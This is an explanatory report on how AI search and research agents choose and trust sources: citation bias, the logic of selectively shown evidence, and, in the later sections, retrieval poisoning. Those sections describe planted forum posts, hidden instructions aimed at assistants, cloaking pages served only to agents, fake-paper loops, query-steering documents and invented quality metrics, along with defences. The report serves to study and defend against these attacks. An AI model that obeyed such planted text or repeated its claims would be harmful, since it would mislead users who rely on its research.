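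Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied 366,087 citations from conversations in which users compared AI search products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% were to news outlets. Yang measured an outlet's political leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its articles on Twitter, which reflects its audience but may not reflect its content. By this measure, all three companies' products favoured left-leaning outlets. They rarely cited outlets with low quality ratings.

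Models from different companies favoured different outlets. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Google's cited indiatimes.com and Perplexity's cited the BBC. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of news sites, models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, while models from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. Users' choices between answers were not significantly related to the leaning or quality of the outlets cited, so user feedback is unlikely to correct a poor selection of sources.

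Citations can't show whether the model or its search engine caused these differences. Amani and colleagues found that the search engines behind four chatbots each concentrated their results on a different set of sites.

### When reputation is good evidence

An agent should use what it knows about a source, because the source's record helps predict things a snippet can't show, such as whether a hotel will honour a booking or a scientific result will hold up. Some of the models' preferences also vary sensibly with the subject. When Khan and colleagues had models recommend papers with different journals' names attached, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision.

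When two items look equally good, an agent has reason to choose the one from the more reliable source every time, even if the difference in reliability is slight. High selection rates for matched items therefore don't show that an agent trusts a source too much. The swapping experiments used false labels, but an agent with no reason to suspect this could reasonably rely on them.

Choosing a worse item because it comes from a preferred source is harder to justify. Suppose a hotel with everything the traveller needs is worth 100 points to her, the same hotel without a lift is worth 70, and a misleading listing is worth nothing. If the preferred site's listings are accurate 95% of the time, its hotel without a lift has an expected value of 66.5 points. The agent should choose it over a hotel with a lift on the other site only if that site's listings are accurate less than 66.5% of the time.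 A gap that large is plausible between a hotel chain's own site and an anonymous post, but much less plausible between two large booking companies. *Source Preference in the Wild* can't show how often the agents were right, because it judged quality from the snippets without checking their accuracy.

Reputation also stops being useful evidence once the agent can see what it was using reputation to predict. Walmart's reputation for low prices helps an agent guess the price of a shirt only when the listing doesn't state it. An agent that still favours Walmart when two listings show the same price needs another reason, such as easier returns. When the price is missing, opening the page would usually be better than guessing. The agents in this study couldn't open pages, so they had to rely on reputation more than an ordinary agent would.

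Some errors, such as counting the same account twice, are clear even without knowing how reliable the sources are. Khan and colleagues also found that models often treated a news outlet differently depending on whether the description gave its age or the year it was established, although the two mean the same thing.

The political results are more ambiguous because an outlet's political leaning may be correlated with its record of accuracy, which, unlike leaning, is a good reason to cite it. Dai and colleagues matched articles by event and relevance but not by the outlets' accuracy, so their result could reflect a preference for either accurate outlets or left-leaning ones. A fairer test would compare equally accurate outlets with different leanings.

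Even a reasonable preference can have bad effects when many agents share it. If one booking site is slightly more reliable than another and every agent uses that difference to break ties, nearly all the bookings will go to the first site. Agents that never choose the second site won't find out if it improves. The preference may also grow stronger if developers train new models on those choices.

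## Reading evidence that someone else has selected

A source can be accurate and still mislead by leaving things out. If a hotel's website quotes three guests who slept well, an agent may be right to believe all three without knowing how many others complained about noise. How much the quotations should raise its confidence depends on how the hotel picked them.

### Why being true is not enough

The Monty Hall problem, which takes its name from a game-show host, shows why the method of selection matters. A prize lies behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers her door 3 instead. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, points out that the right choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors:

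- If he always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, she should switch, which wins two times in three.
- If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize.
- If he opens a door only when she has picked the prize, she should stay with door 1.

She sees the same empty room in all three cases. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain that being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true. The reader of evidence E should therefore use the probability of being shown E, and Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H becomes

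P(H | shown E) = P(H) × P(shown E | H) / P(shown E)

where

P(shown E | H) = P(E is true | H) × P(shown E | E is true, and H)

A naive reader uses only the first factor in the second line. This is harmless if the second factor is the same whether or not H is true. A more general version of this condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random, requires the chance of being shown an item to be the same in every situation in which the item is true. Grünwald and Halpern show that real problems don't often meet this condition.

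### One positive result out of twenty

Suppose a sender wants a reader to approve a plan. The reader thinks the plan is 40% likely to be safe and will approve it if her estimate rises above 50%. The sender has a safety test that is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent across runs. He runs it 20 times and, if any results are positive, shows her one of them.

A naive reader treats this as the result of a single test:

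0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

She approves the plan. But a safe plan is practically certain to produce at least one positive result in 20 tests, and an unsafe plan will do so 88% of the time, since the chance of 20 negatives is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The correct figure is

0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.88) = 0.43

The second factor explains the difference. A safe plan gets about 18 positive results and an unsafe one about two. If the sender picks at random among the positive results, he is about eight times as likely to show any particular one when the plan is unsafe, because he has fewer to choose from. This almost cancels the nine-to-one support that the test result would otherwise give.

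Out of 100 such plans, the naive reader approves all 40 safe ones and 53 of the 60 unsafe ones. She is right about 47% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time had she rejected every plan unseen. She gave up nothing to get the evidence, yet it made her decisions worse. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that she knows how her evidence comes about. A reader who knew the sender's method would reject every plan and be right 60% of the time, so the evidence would neither help nor harm her.

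| Tests the sender ran | Correct belief after seeing one positive | Naive reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 90% |
| 2 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 62% | 75% |
| 10 | 51% | 61% |
| 20 | 43% | 47% |

The naive reader does worse as the sender runs more tests, even though more evidence then exists. *The benefits of being misinformed* (Roel and Staab, 2021) studies this kind of reversal in general and gives conditions under which mistakes in processing information change which source is best for a person.

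If the reader doesn't know how many tests the sender ran, no single figure is correct. She can either give a range for her belief, from 43% to 86%, or assign probabilities to the possible numbers of tests. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* takes the first, more cautious approach, and concludes that a Monty Hall contestant who knows nothing about how the host chooses between two empty doors should remain undecided. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for updating when the selection method is unknown.

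How much evidence the sender is able to show also matters. If he can show three results and produces three positives out of 20, the reader should be 67% confident that the plan is safe, rather than the 99.8% she would reach by ignoring the selection, because an unsafe plan yields three or more positives only about a third of the time. But if he could have shown as many as he liked and produced only one, she should be almost certain that the plan is unsafe, since a safe plan would have given him many more. Yudkowsky makes this point with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads if he chose those three flips before looking, but 16 to 1 that it favours tails if he is reporting every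 head he saw.

Readers often don't know whether a sender is selecting evidence. *Strategic Argumentation* considers advisers who may be honest or may have an agenda, such as a financial adviser who earns a commission on one fund. Suppose half of all senders run one test and report it whatever the result, while the other half run 20 and pick a positive result to report. A reader who can't tell them apart should be 56% confident that the plan is good after seeing a positive result, so she should approve it. She'll be right about 69% of the time overall, more often than if she rejected every plan. But the selective senders will get 93% of their plans approved, because the honest senders make positive results credible enough to act on.

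### Reading silence as bad news

A reader who knows that someone is withholding evidence can draw conclusions from what is missing. Two economists independently worked out this reasoning in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. He knows the number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

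The same reasoning applies step by step when there are many sellers. Suppose an inspector has scored every hotel in a city for quietness, from 1 (noisiest) to 5 (quietest), with equal numbers of hotels at each score. Travellers pay more for a higher expected score, and each hotel decides whether to publish its score.

1. If no hotel publishes, travellers assume a score of 3, so hotels with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing.
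2. The silent hotels now average 2, so those with a 3 publish as well.
3. The average falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish.
4. Only hotels with a 1 are still silent, and their silence identifies them.

Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of the data about his product but can't misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything that matters. On this argument, buyers need a law against lying but not one that forces sellers to disclose.

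Real sellers do keep quiet, however, and Dranove and Jin (2010) begin their review of the theory, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, by asking why. Milgrom himself gives part of the answer in his paper. He notes that his proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests that later work drop this assumption.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) studied company managers who withhold earnings forecasts that they could release at no cost. If investors aren't sure that a manager has a forecast, silence may mean that the forecast is bad or that the manager doesn't have one. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) analyses the same uncertainty and also finds that managers disclose only part of what they know.

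The hotels show how this stops the unravelling. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of them, and travellers can't tell which. For every ten hotels, five have no score and average 3, while the other five have one score each from 1 to 5. If the hotels with a 1 and a 2 don't publish, the seven hotels without a published score average 18/7, or about 2.6. A hotel with a 3 will still publish, but one with a 2 does better by passing for a hotel the inspector never visited. Similarly, a reader who sees one positive test can't treat the absence of others as damning unless she knows the sender ran them.

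A seller may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive. A hotel with a score of 2 gains at most one point by proving that it isn't a 1, so it won't publish its score if publishing costs more than one point is worth. In other cases, the evidence may take the reader too much time and effort to understand. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain his contribution to research on ulcers only by putting the patient through years of medical training. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. The buyer then assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one she has seen. An agent that reads three snippets from a long page is in much the same position if the page's author controls which three it sees.

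Readers may also disagree about what counts as bad news. A hotel above a bar might attract some guests and repel others. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm may choose not to disclose its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free.

Finally, a sender can avoid learning the facts. A hotel that has never measured its noise has no bad score to hide, and a traveller can't infer one from its silence. A sender has more reason to stay ignorant when the reader already leans his way. If the reader in the earlier example thought the plan 60% likely to be safe, she would approve it without a test, and the sender could only lose by running one that she would hear about. She can infer little from his refusal to test unless he has private reasons to expect a bad result.

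Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough, and many are not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold a fact. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and on average they predicted receivers' reactions accurately. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback, which a traveller who visits Lisbon once does not get.

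Readers can also be too suspicious. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome fact. In the example with 20 tests, the selected result should still raise the reader's confidence from 40% to 43%. Someone who already knows the arguments for her own side has no reason to assume that her opponent left out any she hasn't heard.

### The prosecutor who designs the investigation

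Grossman's seller can't change what he knows about his apples. A sender who decides which tests to run has more power, and he can use it without hiding or misreporting any result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, and he must by law report all the results. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

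With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

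The judge knows that exactly half of the defendants whose evidence points to guilt are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict them. She therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Bayes' rule restricts the prosecutor in only one way: the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her starting belief (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). Within that limit, he does best by making her just confident enough to convict as often as possible and leaving her certain of innocence the rest of the time, because any doubts she has when she acquits don't help him. More generally, with two possible actions, if the reader starts with a belief p and needs a belief of at least t to take the action the sender wants, the sender can get that action with probability at most p/t, so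 a judge who convicted only at 90% confidence would convict at most a third of defendants.

The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. With a full investigation, she would have got all 100 right.

The same limit applies to the plan and its tests. If the reader starts with a belief of 40%, needs 50% to approve, and understands what the sender is doing, he can win her approval at most 80% of the time. If he openly commits to running ten tests and showing one positive, he wins it 79% of the time. If she knows that he ran 20, he never wins it, because one positive then raises her belief to only 43%. A sender facing a careful reader therefore does better if he limits his own search for good results.

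All this depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot change the investigation or bury its results once he sees them. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the law or public scrutiny often comes close to ensuring this. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. But the ruling covers only evidence that exists, so a prosecutor can still decline to order a test. Tobacco companies can likewise limit the precision of the outside smoking studies they commission. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the example of a drug company that chooses which animal tests to perform first.

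The sender's advantage shrinks if he might tamper with the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a leader who commissions a central bank report to encourage a firm to invest. If the leader may have influenced the message, the report can fail to raise investment at all, even if it would have done so had the firm fully trusted the bank. The prosecutor's design can fail in the same way because it leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, so she acquits if she suspects even a few faked results.

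### Hearing the other side

Courts deal with selective evidence partly by letting the defence select some too. Proposals to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge rely on the same idea. Suppose an opponent of the plan has access to the same 20 tests and shows the reader one negative result if there is one. Usually both sides have something to show, the two results cancel, and the reader rejects the plan, as she would have without any evidence. But 12% of safe plans pass every test, so the opponent has nothing to show and the reader approves them. Even if she is naive, her accuracy rises from 47% to 65%.

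Competition has protected her from harm here, but she has learned little because each side could show only one result. If each side could show every result that helped its case, she would see all 20 and almost never make a mistake.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) tests the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. If the reader is strategically shrewd and knows which facts matter and what each party wants, she may not need competition, because her scepticism alone can force a single party to disclose. Without that knowledge or shrewdness, competition is not generally enough. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the reader can then get by with less knowledge and shrewdness. In some other settings, she needs both competing parties and her own scepticism.

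Two hotels beside the same building site compete for guests, but neither has a reason to mention the drilling, so an agent that compares their websites won't learn about it. Adding senders can even leave the reader worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information is costly, because one sender's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose.

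### What a reader can do

The reader of the 20 tests has several ways to protect herself, and some work much better than others.

| What the reader does | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Takes the sender's one positive at face value | 47% |
| Rejects every plan unseen, or learns how he selected and allows for it | 60% |
| Also sees an opponent's one negative | 65% |
| Picks one of the 20 tests at random | 90% |
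| Sees all 20 tests | Over 99.9% |

The easiest step is to ask how the sender chose which results to show. A sender who ran only one test has good reason to say so, and if he can prove it, his rivals' refusal to answer suggests that they ran many. He can easily show that he ran a test, but to prove that he ran no others he needs something like a complete log that he couldn't have edited. Even a truthful answer only lets the reader discount the results she has seen, and she still lacks the ones the sender left out.

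Deciding on the tests in advance removes much of the sender's discretion. Major medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial publicly before they enrol any patients, which makes it harder to run several trials and report only the best. Registration wouldn't stop Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, though, because he already announces his investigation and reports the results honestly. To limit him, the judge would need a say in which tests he runs.

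Sampling independently helps more than either, because a single test the reader picks is worth more than any one test the sender picks. The agent in Lisbon could ignore the guests the hotel quotes and read the ten most recent reviews on a site the hotel doesn't control. But if the hotel can get bad reviews taken down, even ten reviews picked at random from the rest are filtered evidence.

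## How planted web content steers an agent's research

Retrieval poisoning means planting text where a search tool will find it, to shape an agent's answer. For example, a hotel that cannot get bad reviews removed can still publish its own pages or post praise on someone else's site. Whoever plants the text needs no access to the agent and usually doesn't know what its user asked.

Planted text can fail at several points. First, a search has to return it. An outsider controls neither the search engine nor the agent's queries, but can write about subjects people often ask about, or add to pages that already rank well. The agent then has to open the page, or at least read its snippet. The outsider controls the title and wording, and the agent is more likely to read the page if it is on a site that agents favour or appears near the top of the results. Next, the agent has to believe the text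 enough to repeat it, which depends largely on what other pages say. The text may also change what the agent searches for next, and therefore which other pages it reads.

### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Businesses want AI systems to recommend them, and an industry has grown up to help. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) defines generative engine optimization, or GEO, as shaping content so that AI answer engines retrieve, cite or name it. Typical techniques include adding statistics and quotations and writing in an authoritative tone. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which such changes made content up to 40% more visible in AI-generated answers.

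Some planted content is useful, such as a measured noise level that a hotel publishes in machine-readable text for agents looking for a quiet room. If the hotel only rewrites its claim of "quiet rooms" in the style of an acoustics report, the agent learns nothing new but may become more confident in the claim. An employee who poses as a delighted guest on a travel forum misleads the agent more, because it then mistakes advertising for independent evidence. A page can also contain instructions that an assistant reads but people don't notice. Virji (2026) warns in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* that such instructions are already nudging assistants toward particular vendors.

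The last two practices depend on deceiving the agent, or its user, about who is speaking to whom. Such deception is a reasonable place to draw the line between marketing and manipulation, although an agent can seldom tell who wrote a forum post. Competition also pushes businesses towards manipulation. Luo and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each site owner gains by manipulating the results.

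Reports from 2026 suggest that the business is growing. Flynn and Fischer report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (2026) that monthly advertising requests from low-quality AI-generated pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. These figures don't measure how often agents recommended the pages. iTech Post's *How Scammers Are Manipulating ChatGPT Shopping Results to Promote Fake Online Stores* (2026) describes outright fraud that exploits the same opportunity.

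Rijo reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, or about 110, though some of the others may have influenced what it wrote. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that, in a test on the live web, researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. No other pages competed with the researchers' posts, because nobody else had written about the concept. Their posts on other topics were mostly not as successful.

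### Many searches, the same pages

An outsider who adds text to a page that already ranks well in search doesn't have to get a new page to rank. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often agents retrieve pages that the public can add to or edit. They gave three open-source deep-research agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved led to user-generated pages on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. More than half of these were on Reddit.

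The agents STORM and OmniThink repeatedly retrieved some of the same pages for different questions. STORM retrieved about 28 pages per question, and 163 user-generated pages appeared for at least two questions on the same topic. OmniThink retrieved only about six pages per question, but it found the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

An agent's queries concern one subject and go to one search engine, which may put the same popular discussions near the top however the agent words them. Many queries may therefore cover less of the web than their number suggests, and each additional query makes the agent more likely to see any one of those pages. If a page appears in the results of 15% of queries, independently each time, the agent's chance of seeing it rises from 15% with one query to 77% with nine.

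Part of the overlap comes from the study's design. The questions on each topic were mostly paraphrases of one another, and the researchers chose topics on which they expected agents to find user-generated pages. Real users also ask the same thing in different words, so the overlap matters, but these rates don't apply to web research in general. On weight-loss supplements, for instance, almost no user-generated page came up repeatedly.

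Commercial products may differ a good deal in how much they rely on user-generated pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. These figures cover only the pages the agents cited, not everything they read.

### From the search results to the report

To test what planted text would do, Zhang and colleagues put software between the search engine and the three open agents. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, promoting something that didn't exist, such as a fictional restaurant. The researchers posted nothing on the live web. They then checked whether the report named the invented item:

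P(report names it) = P(text reaches the agent) × P(report names it | text reaches the agent)

The table shows the results when they altered one page per topic, and when they altered three.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page: text reaches the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| One page: named, if the text reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| One page: named, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
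| Three pages: text reaches the agent | 66.1% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Three pages: named, if the text reached the agent | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Three pages: named, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |

Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the item. Among runs where the planted text reached the agent, 38–51% did (second row of the table). The paper's abstract gives the 38–51% figure without that condition and describes it as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Luo and colleagues repeat the abstract's version in their survey.

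The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM put every altered snippet it received into its notes, while OmniThink kept only the passages most similar to the section it was writing. The subject of the planted text also mattered. When the text reached them, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Each rate comes from a small number of runs.

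The snippet test favours the attacker, because a comment far down a long thread might never appear in the snippet. In another test, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. With three altered pages per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports still named the item. All these agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and a newer one might name the item less often.

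After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already trying this on their pages. The researchers then ran 460 questions about poorly tested supplements through Co-STORM, again using simulated alterations. The planted text reached the agent on 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports recommended or mentioned a compound that doesn't exist, which is worrying because readers may take the product.

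An agent could avoid the problem by excluding user-generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, it read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The research may have suffered more than this suggests, because the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. The Lisbon traveller, for example, may learn about the drilling next door only from other guests' reviews, and excluding reviews would remove the genuine ones along with the fakes. A fixed list of excluded sites would also miss small forums that anyone can edit.

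Anomaly detection is meant to remove only the planted text. One common filter measures how predictable each passage is to a language model and discards the unpredictable ones. Here the planted text was *more* predictable than ordinary posts, so the filter would have tended to discard real people's writing and keep the advertising. Having a language model judge every retrieved snippet would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it judged only user-generated snippets. Zhang and colleagues estimated these increases but didn't test how well this would work.

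They also checked the finished reports for signs of manipulation. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. This is a somewhat lenient test, because the clean reports answered different questions and so would differ anyway. But the planted item usually changes only a sentence or two, which leaves little for a filter that looks for unusual reports to detect.

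Moderators can remove planted text at its source, which protects every agent at once. Sites and often volunteers have to do this work, and a search engine may index a post before anyone deletes it. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted posts survive, but they mention an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

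### Pages that only agents see

A reader who doubts an agent's report can click on its citations, but the page she sees may differ from the one the agent read. Showing different content to different visitors is called cloaking, and websites have long used it to deceive search engines. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site could use cloaking to show agents a manipulated version of the page that people see.

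The security company SPLX built test sites that showed AI tools a different version from the one people saw. SPLX, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) that Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity read the version meant for machines. The test shows that the method works, but it doesn't measure how many real sites use it.

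A site might be able to tell which model is visiting. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies models from how their agents behave on a page, without giving the agent any sign of it. A site could then mislead one company's agent while an auditor who uses another company's model sees nothing wrong. The same signals also have legitimate uses. *FP-Agent* (2026) studies them in seven browsing agents to give website owners finer control over automated visitors.

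Some marketers openly defend cloaking. In *Quick Tip*, King (2026) accepts that Google forbids it but points out that ChatGPT has no such guidelines. He also wants to stop competitors from using ChatGPT to copy a company's content. A publisher who hides a page from agents for that reason does less harm than one who gives them a false page, but in both cases the agent sees different evidence from its user.

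Luo and colleagues suggest fetching each cited page again from an independent location and comparing the two versions. This would require at least one extra visit per page. It would also raise false alarms, because content on legitimate sites, such as hotel prices, can vary with time and place.

### When few other sources exist

An agent may reject a false claim if it finds enough contrary evidence, but on obscure subjects there may be none. Disinformation researchers call such a gap a data void. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The researchers looked for subjects where they expected this problem, so the rate for ordinary political questions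 should be much lower.

GDI suggests keeping an updated list of sites linked to hostile states and excluding them. This is narrower than excluding all user-generated pages, but the list would always lag behind new sites. It would also remove material that a user may need to find out what a government is claiming. GDI accepts that an agent can cite such a source responsibly if it names the source and supplies the missing context.

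The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. One answer from a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

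The language of a question can strongly affect which sources appear in an assistant's answer. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share didn't rise before the vote, though a campaign aimed at the election might be expected to raise it. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

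Each of these figures combines successful planting with other causes. An assistant can repeat state media because its search engine ranks them highly, even if nobody wrote the articles for machines. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots give users content from sanctioned Russian outlets, which is a legal problem even when the user asked for it and nobody steered the chatbot.

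In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program called POTEMKIN that changes what an agent's tools return. To study belief separately, they had agents judge whether claims were true after reading ten passages, some of them poisoned. With no poisoned passages, 7.9% of the agents' definite verdicts were wrong. This rose to 40.2% with one poisoned passage, 55.8% with three, and only 57.9% with five. Passages written like neutral news reports misled the agents more often than those written like academic papers or rumours.

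Those five models date from 2024. Newer models did better on average when given five poisoned passages, and their error rates ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In both tests the attacker controlled what the search tool returned, which is much harder than publishing a page. The results therefore show what happens once planted text has reached the agent, as does the second row of the earlier table.

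### False trails

POTEMKIN also tests whether an agent can waste effort without believing anything false. The agents explored a network of 9,878 real scientific papers by following their references, with a limit of ten tool calls. Zhan and colleagues added fake papers whose references led to one another in a loop.

| Model | Entered the loop | Share of steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 19.4% |
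| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 99.0% | 56.9% |

An agent may have to look at a paper to discover that it's fake, so wasted steps are a better measure of harm than whether the agent enters the loop. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent under a fifth of their steps on fake papers, whereas the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent about half once they entered the loop. An agent can also have a low entry rate because it does very little. Llama-3-70B entered the loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it followed references properly in just 8 of 450 runs and entered the loop in 7 of those 8.

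Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding false trails are separate abilities, but their results support this only weakly, because among the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. This comparison leaves out Llama, which was barely tested.

### Changing the next question

A false page does more damage if it gives the agent a new question to pursue. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in GPT Researcher, an open-source deep-research agent that breaks each question into smaller ones. An agent asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion might find planted documents claiming that the mainstream approach has failed and that sonofusion, which uses sound, is taking over. It then adds a question about sonofusion to its plan, and searching for that question returns more of the planted documents.

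FORGE's documents support one another, so they look like independent sources that agree. The researchers used five per question on 25 questions, and the documents had to outrank real web pages in a simulated search. To measure the damage, a language model picked 30 claims from each report and checked which ones matched the planted documents:

severity = total weight of matching claims / total weight of all 30 claims

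The researchers themselves chose the weights, which are 4 for a simple factual claim and 8 for a claim that frames the whole subject. Average severity was 26.4%, ranging from 14.2% for questions comparing methods to 35.1% for those forecasting trends.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the agent's questions or from the evidence it found. They took the smaller questions from runs with one or five planted documents, then searched for answers to each set with either one or five planted documents available.

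| Questions taken from a run with | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the questions in the first row, four extra documents made no difference. Changing the questions raised severity by 8.7 points even with only one document available. The bottom-right figure is for the same conditions as the main experiment, which gave 26.4%, so differences of about three points may be chance, but the gap between the rows is larger than that.

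Pan and colleagues' defence, Root Query Anchoring, repeats the user's original question to the model each time it plans further research. On ten of the questions, it cut severity from 38.5% to 18.3% and raised a report quality score from 0.50 to 0.62. It needs no retraining and hardly any extra computation. But it doesn't remove planted documents from the results, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write documents that stay close to the original question.

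### Changing what counts as good

Luo and colleagues tested a method they call agenda seeding. The planted pages introduce an invented measure of quality, such as a stability index for portable batteries, and report that a product leads on it. They never claim that the product is the best overall. An agent that accepts the measure may then recommend the product by reasoning correctly from a false standard.

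The researchers built a small artificial web covering 20 types of product, with five invented products of each type. Within each type, one product was clearly the best, and the attacker used three planted pages to promote the third best. For comparison, the researchers also tested pages that simply praised the product, with and without an instruction to AI assistants. The table shows how often three models made the promoted product their top choice.

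| Planted pages | 18 ordinary pages per product type | 6 ordinary pages per product type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Praise | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and an instruction | 5% | 1% |
| An invented measure | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the pages of praise in every run and nearly always cited them, but other pages contradicted the claim that the product was best, while none contradicted the importance of the invented measure. The failure of praise here doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' higher success rates, because they only needed the report to name an item, such as a restaurant in a list of recommendations, whereas here the product had to rank first.

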